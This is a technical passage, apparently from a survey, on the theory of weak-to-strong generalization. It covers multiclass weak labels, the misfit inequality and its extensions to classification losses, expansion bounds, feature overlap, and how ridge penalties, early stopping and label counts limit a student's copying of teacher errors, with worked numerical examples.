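With two classes, a weak label is the sign of one weighted sum of features, and the average product of that label with any feature has a simple formula that depends on one correlation. With *k* classes, the weak label is the class with the largest of *k* weighted sums, each of which may contain millions of features. The corresponding average is taken over the inputs on which one class outscores the other *k* − 1, and the scores can be correlated and differ in size.

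Differences in scale between class scores matter more as the number of classes grows. Among 1,000 otherwise identical independent scores, one with a 10% larger standard deviation is the highest more than twice as often as each of the others. Wu and Sahai's multiclass paper describes this problem for the features that define the true classes, where constant differences in variance produce polynomially large differences in class size. A teacher whose scores differ in scale would produce unbalanced weak labels in the same way.

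Correct multiclass labels already posed a milder version of the problem. Each label depends on all *k* defining features, so removing one feature from XXᵀ no longer makes the matrix independent of the labels. The multiclass paper removes several features with the Woodbury formula and then applies a new form of the Hanson-Wright inequality that takes advantage of sparse labels. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 classes, the sum that carries a class's signal is about 32. The standard inequality allows random deviations of order 100, which would hide the signal, while the new one limits them to about 3. These tools should help with weak labels too, but they control deviations from an average, and the main difficulty with weak labels is the average itself.

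No multiclass proof seems to have appeared by October 2026 for a student that interpolates one-hot weak labels. A multiclass theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) instead assumes that the student receives the teacher's probabilities for all classes and picks the closest match from a restricted family of functions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) covers two classes, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) covers regression.

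### Training a multiclass student on weak multilabels

Wu and Sahai sketch a way round the obstacle. The teacher gives the student the signs of all *k* scores, and the student trains one interpolator on each set of signs. At test time the student picks the class with the highest score.

The signs of the features are not enough to determine the class. In the example with four classes, three signs are positive, and only the sizes of the features identify the second class as correct. The student's scores preserve those sizes because each score is approximately its defining feature times a common factor, plus noise. If the ratio of survival to contamination grows as a power of *n*, the noise eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the top two features, which shrinks only logarithmically. The ratio does not have to outgrow *k*, as it does under the all-labels-right criterion. The argument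 looks sound for features of equal variance, but it is a sketch and the paper states no formal theorem.

It leads to a surprising claim: a student can succeed with weak multilabels where it would fail with the same number of correct one-hot labels. In terms of the revised threshold, correct one-hot labels require

*u* > 1 − min{1 − *r*, τ_strong} + *t*,

while weak multilabels replace *t* by max{0, −τ_weak}. The weak labels need fewer examples whenever the number of classes grows faster than 1/ρ², the price of a weak label.

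Apart from a common factor, the squared ratio is (2/π)·ρ² for weak signs and *c*ₖ²·*k*/(*k* − 1)² for correct one-hot labels. As before, the table assumes that the student copies a negligible part of the teacher's errors.

| Number of classes | One-hot labels worth one full set of correct signs | Teacher's accuracy per sign at which weak signs equal correct one-hot labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
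| 10 | 2.2 | 74% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 54% |

In this example, the student from the worked case has 100 classes (*t* = 0.5) and a teacher with exponents (1.6, 0.75, 0.6). The teacher's accuracy on each sign is 65% at *n* = 10,000 and tends to 50% as *n* grows. With about 63,000 examples (*u* = 1.2), the student's ratio is 1.6 when it trains on the weak signs and 1.1 when it trains on correct one-hot labels. In the same limit, the student trained on weak signs approaches perfect accuracy, while the one trained on correct one-hot labels approaches guessing. The published threshold, which is 1.15 for the weak signs and 1.3 for the one-hot labels, gives the same result.

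However, this comparison is between two label formats. A one-hot label with 100 classes carries less than 7 bits of information, while 100 signs can carry up to 100 bits. Correct signs would still be better than weak ones. The teacher also had the advantage of training on *n* correct multilabels, which someone with multiclass data would not have.

Wu and Sahai remark that the teacher could train on one-hot labels instead, and that this would change only the conditions under which the teacher counts as failing. By the calculation above, it would also affect the student. Each of the teacher's classifiers would train on only *n*/*k* positives, so for a teacher with negative τ_weak, ρ² would fall by a factor of about *k*. The student would then need about *k* times as many weak labels, and weak labels would lose their advantage over correct one-hot labels. The advantage remains if τ_weak is positive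 and *t* is below 1 − *r*_weak. Such a teacher's features are good enough for two classes, but too many classes can still reduce it to guessing.

One-hot training also changes what the teacher's signs mean. The teacher's score for a class follows that class's feature minus the average of all *k* defining features. With four classes, the correlation between this difference and the feature is only 0.87. A student that imitated the difference perfectly would get each multilabel sign right at most 83% of the time. Subtracting the average doesn't affect which single class is chosen, because the same amount is subtracted from every score.

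### Hard labels or scores

With many classes, a label that gives only the teacher's top class discards most of what the teacher has learned about the others. Wu and Sahai connect this to the use of soft labels in distillation, where the student trains on the teacher's output for every class, as in the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues.

In the toy model, nearly all of the benefit comes from labels that cover every class. Replacing a one-hot label with *k* correct signs saves 90% of examples at 100 classes and 98% at 1,000. Replacing the *k* signs with *k* numerical scores saves 36%, as in the binary case, regardless of the number of classes. A near-random teacher's low alignment reduces the saving from using signs, but this loss does not grow with the number of classes, while the saving does.

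## Teacher errors that the student cannot fit

Wu and Sahai's student can represent every mistake its teacher makes but has too few labels to learn them. Several other theories assume instead that the teacher makes some mistakes that no choice of the student's weights can reproduce. Training cannot pass those mistakes on, however many labels there are.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple result of this kind for regression. Each model has a fixed representation of the inputs, and the student trains only a function on top of its own, typically a linear layer. The error of a model is its average squared difference from the truth on new inputs, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the teacher. If the student ends up as close to the teacher as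 it can get, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

Suppose three equally likely inputs have true values 2, 2 and 5, and the teacher predicts 1, 3 and 6. The student's features are identical for the first two inputs, so it has to give both the same value. Its closest match to the teacher is 2, 2 and 6, which corrects the two errors it can't represent and copies the third in full. The teacher's error is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, the misfit is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and the student's error is 1/3.

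The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The trained student is then the point nearest to the teacher among all the functions the student can express. The proof assumes that the truth is also one of these functions and that the set of them is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A small step from the student towards the truth therefore stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the teacher. This means that the angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality. If the student can express every linear function of its features, the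 angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit, as in the example.

### When the truth is out of reach

The premise that the student can express the truth matters most. If the teacher and student stay the same but the true values are 1, 3 and 6, the teacher is perfect. The student still predicts 2, 2 and 6, and the misfit is still 2/3, but it is now how much larger the student's error is than the teacher's. The weak labels and the student's fit to them are the same in both cases, so misfit alone does not show whether the student is better or worse than the teacher.

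Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal experimentally. They built artificial tasks on a random five-layer network and trained an eight-layer student and a two-layer teacher to learn representations from ten of them. On 100 new tasks, the student's gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, the student's loss of accuracy was about equal to the misfit. The same happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data to five tasks with 250 examples each, because the eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. In the bi-level ensemble, too, the larger model is not necessarily the stronger one.

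A second theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and sees only *m* weak labels. The bound gains a term of order √ε, where ε is the student's smallest possible error, and terms that shrink like *m*^(−1/4). These corrections are large. An ε of 0.01 adds about 0.1, ignoring constants, and halving the *m*^(−1/4) terms takes 16 times as many labels.

The corrections mattered on real data. Charikar and colleagues predicted molecular properties with a 12-layer student and eight much smaller teachers. Gain and misfit rose together, but on one dataset the teacher's error minus the misfit was negative for four of the eight teachers. The lowest value was −0.89, for a student whose actual error was 1.39. The simple inequality limits the student's error to at most this difference, and no error can be negative, so at least one of its premises must have failed.

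They also suggest using this difference to choose among students trained by different teachers. The rule found the best of the eight students on two of three datasets. However, it requires the teacher's true error, and anyone who has the correctly labelled examples needed to measure that could use them to measure each student's error directly.

Convexity seems to matter less. A linear layer satisfies it, but adding a sigmoid breaks it, because the average of two sigmoid curves is not a sigmoid curve. In the artificial tasks, the gain still tracked the misfit with a sigmoid or either of two other nonlinear functions on the output.

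### Classification losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the inequality to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The geometric argument works for all Bregman divergences, a family of difference measures that includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals a KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the task.

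KL divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training minimises the divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, but the theorem requires minimising the divergence from the student's to the teacher's. Suppose a student cannot distinguish two inputs to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Ordinary training averages the probabilities and predicts 0.75, while the reversed objective averages the log-odds and predicts 0.79. The guarantee covers only the second prediction, though the first may be closer to the truth in a given case.

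Mulgund and Pabbaraju get round the lack of convexity by training a weighted average of *k* logistic classifiers on the student's representation. This adds an error term of order √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes. They still assume that the student can express the true function, and their guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy.

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments, GPT-2 taught three larger models from the same family on four text datasets, with *k* = 100. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. But the misfit was consistently greater than the gain, partly because the students had substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. When they measured errors against the best student's predictions instead of the true labels, the gain and misfit were closer.

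*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops both convexity and the assumption about the truth for its classification bounds. It proves that the student's KL error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times √misfit. The student's error may be higher or lower, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. It does limit the gain, because a student that copies the teacher closely cannot be much better.

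Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With two classes, the calibration errors of student and teacher differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the misfit in KL divergence. The bound is loose, since a misfit of 0.05 allows a difference of 22 percentage points. When they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless replies, students of larger teachers were more accurate, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as the teacher grew.

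Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also drop both premises but keep the direction of the inequality. They average over the randomness in the teacher's training as well as over inputs. For squared loss, their proof gives an exact identity:

student's error = teacher's error − misfit + 2 · average of (truth − student)(T̄ − student),

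where every term is an average over teachers. T̄ is the mean prediction of all the teachers that could have led to this particular student, which they call the posterior mean teacher. If the student's predictions equal T̄, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit, whether or not the student can express the truth.

This moves the difficulty into a condition that one can rarely check, because T̄ generally cannot be computed. In place of T̄, Xu and colleagues used the average of the predictions of several teachers trained on separate data. With GPT-2 and Qwen models, students of the averaged teacher had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher. This result agrees with the theory, but the averaged teacher also supplies better labels, which alone could explain the lower loss.

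Their cross-entropy version of the inequality improves when the student is confident, which is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that a confidence term helped. It also suggests reversing the cross-entropy when the teacher is unsure. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, with Qwen-7B as the teacher and Qwen-14B as the student, accuracy was 67.9% with the ordinary loss, 69.1% with the reversed loss and 70.9% with a weighted sum of the two. On a harmlessness dataset, the reversed loss alone did slightly worse than the ordinary loss for the same pair of models.

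### Errors that neighbouring inputs contradict

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification directly, without measuring distances between functions. The teacher may abstain on some inputs, so the student can improve on it in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the teacher on the inputs the teacher labels. In coverage expansion, the student predicts well on the inputs the teacher leaves unlabelled.

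Every input has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a sentence. The student is robust at an input if it gives the whole neighbourhood the same label. Suppose 100 positive film reviews form 20 groups of five paraphrases, and the teacher mislabels one review in each group. A robust student must give each group a single label. If it labels a group negative, it disagrees with the teacher on four of the five reviews, but if it labels the group positive, it disagrees on only one. The robust student that best fits the teacher's labels is therefore right on all 100 reviews, even though it disagrees with the teacher on 20.

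If the same 20 mistakes fill four whole groups, the student can copy them all. The teacher's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how its mistakes are arranged.

Expansion is the property that separates these cases. Consider the inputs of one true class, and take any set that contains a share *u* of the correctly labelled ones. Expansion with constant *c* requires the neighbours of this set to include more than a share *c*·*u* of the mislabelled ones. The theorem needs this only for sets above a minimum size on which some possible student is both robust and right. If α is the teacher's error rate within the class, and below one half, then

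student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5*c*) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] · (share of inputs where the student is not robust).

When the mistakes are spread over all 20 groups, *c* can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the bound is about 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.1, half the teacher's error. When the mistakes fill four groups, *c* and the disagreement are both 0, and the bound is 0.2, so it guarantees no improvement.

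For unlabelled inputs, Lang and colleagues assume that these have neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. In the ideal case, with a fully robust student and *c* = 1, the bound is

(disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α).

If a student disagrees with 26% of the labels from a teacher with a 20% error rate, the student is wrong on at most 10% of the unlabelled inputs. The figure would be the same if the teacher's errors were random label flips. The regular neighbourhood structure thus makes the teacher's mistakes behave like random noise.

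Lang and colleagues tested this with a crude rule as the teacher for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly by giving weight to just these two words, but their student was a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained sentence model. The errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

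| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error | Bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, truly negative | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Labelled, truly positive | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Unlabelled, truly negative | abstains | 16% | 37% |
| Unlabelled, truly positive | abstains | 29% | 33% |

Measured expansion on the labelled reviews was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. As the theory predicts, it was higher for the class in which the student corrected the teacher's errors. But the test used only one small dataset. Because finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, Lang and colleagues searched only among sets produced by students they had trained, which can overestimate expansion.

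Ordinary classifiers do not meet the requirement of full robustness. A further theorem replaces it with the weaker assumption that the student usually gives neighbouring inputs the same label, but also requires a form of expansion that does not depend on a few rare neighbours.

### Features with little overlap

The inequality and the expansion bounds take the teacher's mistakes as given. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study where these mistakes come from when both models can learn the task. In their regression setting, the *n* true labels contain random noise, and the teacher's error is mostly variance, the part of its predictions that would change with a different draw of that noise.

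They assume that the features relevant to the task occupy only a few directions in each model. The number of these directions is the model's intrinsic dimension, d_T for the teacher and d_S for the student. The overlap, d_∩, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. It is 0 if the sets are at right angles, and equals the smaller dimension if one set contains the other. With enough labels at both stages, the teacher's variance is proportional to d_T/*n*, and the student's to

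d_∩/*n* + (d_S/*m*) · (d_T − d_∩)/*n*.

The student inherits the teacher's variance in full where their features overlap. Elsewhere, the teacher's errors depend on features the student lacks, so they act like independent noise and average out as *m* grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. The teacher uses the car's shape, which takes many features to describe, and the student uses the logo, which takes few. If the teacher has learned something false about shapes, its mistakes are nearly unrelated to the logos.

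With *n* = 1,000, *m* = 10,000, d_T = 100 and noise variance 1, the teacher's variance is 0.1, and the student's variance depends on the overlap as follows.

| Student's dimension | Overlap | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 |

A student can improve on the teacher even when the teacher has all of the student's features, as in the third row, because the student cannot represent the teacher's errors in the other 80 directions. The student does not improve when the two models have exactly the same features.

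This explanation covers only errors that come from noise in the teacher's training data, not systematic errors, which the teacher would make with any draw of the labels. In the language experiments by Xu and colleagues, the systematic part of the students' test loss was much larger than the variance, and using larger students mainly reduced the systematic part. Variance reduction can therefore explain only a small part of those gains.

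### Applying the bounds to Wu and Sahai's student

Wu and Sahai's student has zero misfit on its training inputs, and because it can represent the teacher, the misfit inequality guarantees no gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the function nearest to such a teacher is the teacher itself, so both the misfit and the guaranteed gain are zero. A student with few labels does not reach that function, and its misfit on new inputs is positive, but the sampling terms then dominate the bound. In the worked example, the student has 100 million weights and 158,489 labels. Measuring its complexity by the number of weights gives a sampling term of about (631)^(1/4), or 5, while the teacher's squared error is at most 2 when its scores and the true scores have variance 1.

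Squared error becomes uninformative as the teacher approaches chance. Suppose the student can represent the true score but none of the teacher's errors, which is the ideal case for the inequality. If the teacher's alignment is ρ, its error is 2 − 2ρ, the misfit is 1 − ρ², and the student's error is (1 − ρ)². The student's error is 0.71 when the teacher is right 55% of the time and 0.94 when it is right 51% of the time. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, so the inequality can't be used to distinguish this student from one that has learned almost nothing, even though this student's scores all have the correct sign and its classification accuracy is therefore 100%.

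Xu and colleagues analyse a very large student that can represent its teacher but has fewer labels than input dimensions, much as in Wu and Sahai's model. Let γ be the ratio of labels to dimensions, and let B be the variance of each of the teacher's weights around a fixed mean. As the numbers of labels and dimensions grow, the misfit tends to B(1 − γ) and the extra term in Xu and colleagues' identity tends to zero, so the student provably has a lower squared error than the teacher.

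However, this example keeps the length of the mean weight vector bounded while the number of noisy weights grows, so the teacher's predictions approach pure noise. The student does better because its predictions are smaller, and always predicting zero would do better still. If the truth is the teacher's mean weight vector, a student with γ = 0.5 has about half the teacher's squared error, but its average alignment with the truth is only about 70% of the teacher's. All input directions have equal variance here, so no favoured directions protect the signal.

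The variance formula of Dong and colleagues does not apply to Wu and Sahai's teacher. The formula requires at least as many true labels as the teacher has feature directions, but the teacher in the worked example has 2.5 million features and 10,000 labels. Under the subset ensemble, the overlap between the teacher's and student's features would also be complete, and the formula predicts no gain in that case.

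The expansion bound applies to any teacher that is better than chance, but its factor 2α/(1 − 2α) grows rapidly as the teacher's accuracy approaches chance. The factor is 9 when the teacher is right 55% of the time and 49 when it is right 51% of the time. If the student is not robust on 2% of inputs, this adds 18 percentage points to the bound in the first case and 98 in the second.

The idea behind the expansion bound applies to Wu and Sahai's model better than the bound itself does. In this model, inputs can be treated as neighbours if they differ only in their unfavoured features. Even a nearly random teacher labels slightly more than half of a typical input's neighbours correctly, provided its errors in favoured directions are small. A student that ignored the unfavoured features would have to give all these neighbours the same label, and the majority label would fit best. The minimum-norm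 student comes close to this once it has enough labels.

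## Teacher errors that the student can fit: regularisation, early stopping and the number of labels

A student that can represent all of its teacher's errors will copy them if it has enough labels and trains for long enough. It can outperform the teacher only if it copies the teacher imperfectly. Penalising large weights, stopping training early or using fewer labels can each prevent a perfect copy.

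### How much of the teacher gets through

Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), gradient descent from zero weights and minimum-norm interpolation all share a useful property. For given inputs, the student's weights are a linear function of its labels. Let T stand for this function, and let the teacher's scores be the true scores plus an error. Then

student − truth = T(error) − (truth − T(truth)).

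*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on this identity. T(error) is the part of the teacher's error that the student imitates, and the bracket is the part of the truth that the student fails to learn.

Each training rule multiplies the teacher's score along a direction of variance λ by a factor between 0 and 1.

| What limits the copying | Factor | Example | λ = 100 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
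| Ridge penalty *b*, unlimited labels | λ/(λ + *b*) | *b* = 10 | 91% | 9% |
| Training time *t*, unlimited labels | 1 − e^(−λ*t*) | *t* = 0.03 | 95% | 3% |
| *m* labels, fewer than features | λ/(λ + *b*ₘ) on average | *b*ₘ = 10 | 91% | 9% |

The number *b*ₘ is the value that makes the factors of all *d* directions add up to *m*, so it grows as labels become scarcer. On average, a shortage of labels therefore works like a ridge penalty. It also adds random error, because the training inputs happen to cover some directions better than others.

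If every factor is 1, the student copies the teacher exactly. If all the factors are equal but below 1, the student scales down the teacher's scores without changing their signs, so its squared error changes but its classification accuracy doesn't. To classify better than the teacher, the student needs larger factors for the true signal than for the teacher's error.

We can use these factors to calculate where imitation begins in the worked example, both in the bi-level ensemble and with the intermediate level of variance that Wu and Sahai suggest adding. The example has 100 million features, a true direction with variance 251 and a teacher that is right 62% of the time. The table assumes that the student receives the teacher's scores and that the teacher's error lies in a direction with variance 1, 10 or 100 in the student's features. The accuracies include the random error from the finite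 number of labels.

| Weak labels | Error direction has variance 1 | Variance 10 | Variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,119 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 158,489 | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| 500,000 | 89% | 88% | 69% |
| 1 million | 89% | 86% | 66% |
| 10 million | 78% | 70% | 63% |
| 100 million | 62% | 62% | 62% |

In the first column, which is the bi-level ensemble, accuracy peaks at around 500,000 labels, slightly beyond the range of the published theorem. With 10 million labels the student has already learned 97% of the truth, so further labels mostly let through more of the teacher's error. With as many labels as features, it is a perfect copy. (If the student received only signs, its accuracy would be somewhat lower, and the copy would become exact only as the labels far outnumbered the features.)

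In the last column, the student starts to imitate the teacher while it still has a hundred times more features than labels. This agrees with Wu and Sahai's conjecture that an intermediate variance can lead to imitation in an overparameterised student, but does not prove it, because the calculation uses approximate formulas and covers only one example.

### Compensating for a missing penalty

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse regression on *d* Gaussian features that all have variance 1. The teacher fits *n* labels that contain noise of variance σ², and the student fits the teacher's scores on *m* fresh inputs. Both minimise

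average squared error + *b* · (length of the weight vector)²,

but with different penalties, *b*_T for the teacher and *b*_S for the student. The results hold in the limit where *n*, *m* and *d* grow in proportion.

The best penalty for the teacher is σ²·*d*/*n*. If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, no choice of *b*_S makes the student better than the teacher. If it is smaller, the result depends on the number of weak labels:

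- With more labels than features, the student outperforms the teacher for every *b*_S between zero and some upper limit.
- With fewer labels than features, *b*_S has to lie between a lower and an upper limit, and these limits exist only if the teacher is bad enough.

The mechanism is easiest to see with unlimited weak labels, where the student's weights are the teacher's divided by 1 + *b*_S. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, the noise variance is 0.5, and the teacher has twice as many labels as features and no penalty. The teacher's squared error, excluding label noise, is then 0.5. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. A student with a penalty *b*_S of 0.5 shrinks the teacher's weights by a third, which lowers the error to 0.33. A student with a penalty above 2 shrinks them too much and does worse than the teacher. With its own best penalty of 0.25, the teacher would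 have had an error of 0.28, so the student removes only part of the error that the teacher could have avoided.

In general, if an unpenalised teacher has more labels than features and a squared error of *e*, the best such student has an error of *e*/(1 + *e*). The improvement shrinks as the teacher gets better. At *e* = 0.01, the student's error is 0.0099.

A student with fewer labels than features also loses part of the truth. Moniri and Hassani's formula for the errors implies that such a student can outperform an unpenalised teacher of this kind only if the teacher's error is above

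1 / (4*g* − 1 − 4√(*g*² − *g*)), where *g* = *d*/*m*.

This threshold is 1/3 when *m* is just below *d*, 0.74 when *m* is half of *d*, and close to 1 when *m* is much smaller than *d*. The condition printed in their theorem reverses both the inequality and the sign in front of the root. This looks like a slip, because the printed condition would allow a student with half as many labels as features to outperform an almost perfect teacher.

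None of this improves classification. When all features have the same variance, the training rule favours no direction, so on average it returns a scaled-down version of the teacher's direction, plus random error. In the example with unlimited labels, each model's score has the correct sign 80% of the time.

Moniri and Hassani also consider a weighted penalty, heavier for some directions than for others. With a weighting that suits the task, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best plain penalty. Suppose the truth in the example above lies within a known tenth of the directions, and the student heavily penalises the rest. This removes 90% of the teacher's noise, lowering the squared error from 0.5 to 0.05 and raising the accuracy of the signs from 80% to 93%.

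Penalising a feature four times as heavily is equivalent to halving the feature and using a plain penalty. The weighting therefore plays the same role as the favoured variance in Wu and Sahai's model. Moniri and Hassani likewise suggest that the weighting could come from better pretraining or from an architecture suited to the task.

### Stopping before the errors arrive

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) models the teacher and student as two-layer networks. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. The student is stronger only because it has many more random units.

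The teacher has the best second layer possible for its units, as if it had trained on unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from having too few units. The student starts from zero and learns from the teacher's output on unlimited inputs. A sufficiently wide student would eventually copy the teacher perfectly, so it can improve on the teacher only if training stops early.

To see where the gain comes from, scale the true function so that its average square is 1, and let L be the teacher's squared error. The teacher is the closest match to the truth that its units allow, and by the geometry of projections

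teacher = (1 − L) · truth + spurious part,

where the spurious part is uncorrelated with the truth and has an average square of L(1 − L). The teacher's error is therefore the sum of two terms:

L = L² + L(1 − L).

L² is the error from underestimating the truth, and L(1 − L) is the error from adding something false. If L is 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09.

The wide student learns along a fixed set of directions, which are functions of the input, and it learns faster along those with higher variance. If the truth lies along a high-variance direction and the spurious part lies along low-variance ones, there is a period when the student has learned nearly all of the truth and almost none of the spurious part. The table gives the student's error for L = 0.1 when the true direction has a hundred times the variance of the others. One unit of time is how long the student takes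 to learn 63% of the teacher's score along the true direction.

| Training time | Share learned along the true direction | Share learned along the others | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

The best result is close to L², or 0.01. The student can't do better in this example because it starts from zero and never amplifies what it learns from the teacher. It therefore reproduces the teacher's underestimate in full.

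For truths spread over several directions, Medvedev and colleagues proved a slightly weaker limit, in which the student's error is at least three quarters of L². The factor comes from a geometric fact. A rule whose factors all lie between 0 and 1 always leaves the student inside the sphere that has the zero function and the teacher at opposite ends of a diameter. The squared distance from the truth to this sphere is

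¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))².

This is close to L² for small L, and its ratio to L² is smallest at L = 2/3, where it is exactly 3/4. The limit would not apply to a student that could scale up its output or started with some knowledge of the task.

The limit also means that early stopping cannot give the student of an almost useless teacher a low squared error. If L is 0.99, a student that removed the whole spurious part would still have an error of 0.98. As with the misfit inequality, such a student could still classify every input correctly, so the limit does not contradict Wu and Sahai's theorem.

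Medvedev and colleagues also proved how close the student comes to the limit. For networks with linear units, its error is of order L², up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, they obtained L^1.49. If the teacher's error L is 0.01, these are about 0.0001 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Oliveira and Paquette closed this gap for ReLU units in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the truth is a spherical harmonic, a kind of wave on the sphere that varies more rapidly the higher its degree *k*. If the teacher has *d*^α units with α above *k*, its error is of order *d*^(*k*−α) and the best student's is of order *d*^(2(*k*−α)). With 100 dimensions, a truth of degree 1 and a teacher of 10,000 units,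 these rates give about 0.01 for the teacher and 0.0001 for the student.

The theorem assumes Gaussian universality, which means that in high dimensions real ReLU features give the same errors as the Gaussian variables that replace them in the formulas. Oliveira and Paquette report that simulations agree closely with the formulas. The ReLU result of Medvedev and colleagues needs a similar assumption.

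The gain is smaller in two cases. If the truth is too complex for the teacher to learn at all, the student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor. If the truth combines harmonics of different degrees, they may require incompatible stopping times. With 100 dimensions, the student needs about 100 times as long to learn a harmonic of degree 2 as one of degree 1. By the time it has learned the slower part of the truth, it may also have copied teacher errors that it would have avoided by stopping sooner.

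Choosing the stopping time is difficult in practice because the best time depends on the truth, which can't be determined from the weak labels. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the teacher, the student and all the unlabelled data are identical but the truth differs. Training on the weak labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Without some true labels, nobody could tell which situation they were in. Burns and colleagues likewise needed true labels to find their best stopping points.

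### Too few labels to copy

Zeinalpour and Najafi removed all of these advantages. In their first model, teacher and student have the same features and both are minimum-norm interpolators, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still outperform the teacher, but only if it is trained on fewer weak labels than there are features, since otherwise it copies the teacher exactly.

The task is regression on Gaussian features, and the teacher's labels contain noise. Unequal variances are essential, since with equal variances the student's average error would be

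(*m*/*d*) · (teacher's error) + (1 − *m*/*d*) · (error of always predicting zero).

Such a student outperforms its teacher only if the teacher does worse than predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore use power-law variances, *i*^(−α) for the *i*-th feature. The student then keeps more of the teacher's score in high-variance directions than in low-variance ones.

If α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms the teacher whenever *m* is a fixed fraction of *d*, however small, provided *d* is large enough. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, the fraction has to exceed a critical value. A sharper fall-off concentrates the true signal in a few directions. The student has to learn these almost completely before the noise it removes elsewhere outweighs the signal it loses.

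In simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 labels, the student outperformed the teacher in the following ranges.

| α | Noise variance | Weak labels with which the student was better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | more than about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | more than about 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | one or two, or more than about 29 |

All of these ranges end at 400 labels, and the gain shrinks to zero as *m* approaches that number.

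These results support the earlier recalculation in which a model improved by training on its own labels. In both cases, the teacher and student had the same features and training rule, and using too few fresh inputs hurt performance.

However, a classifier can tolerate losing much more of the signal than a regression model can. In the worked example with 158,489 labels, the student keeps only about 28% of the teacher's score along a favoured direction, but that is 180 times the share it keeps along an unfavoured one.

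In Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, the student does have an advantage. They take the linear version of Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature networks and train the student to convergence. Either the number of weak labels or the number of the student's units can now prevent it from copying the teacher perfectly. The smaller of these two numbers determines how much of the teacher's error the student learns. It has to be large enough for the student to learn the true function, but small enough to stop it from learning some of the teacher's error. Increasing the larger number only reduces random error.

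The effect of adding labels can therefore reverse more than once. One of their settings has 400 input dimensions, 20 of which determine the true labels, with 16 units for the teacher and 320 for the student. According to their formulas, the student outperforms the teacher with between 45 and 143 weak labels. With more labels it does worse than the teacher, especially near 320, where the number of labels equals the number of student units and the fit becomes unstable. Above about 650 labels the student outperforms the teacher again, and additional labels only help, because its limited number of units now filters the errors. The simulations agreed closely with the formulas except near 320 labels.

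In this second model, the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more units, because each network draws its own random units and a student of the same size would lose some of what the teacher had learned. In the first model, the student can outperform a teacher of equal capacity.

The number of labels can also determine the length of training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, so that a run on *m* labels has *m* steps. Its error bound divides the directions at a cut-off that depends on the initial step size γ. Training essentially learns the directions whose variance is above

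2 · ln *m* · log₂*m* / (γ*m*)

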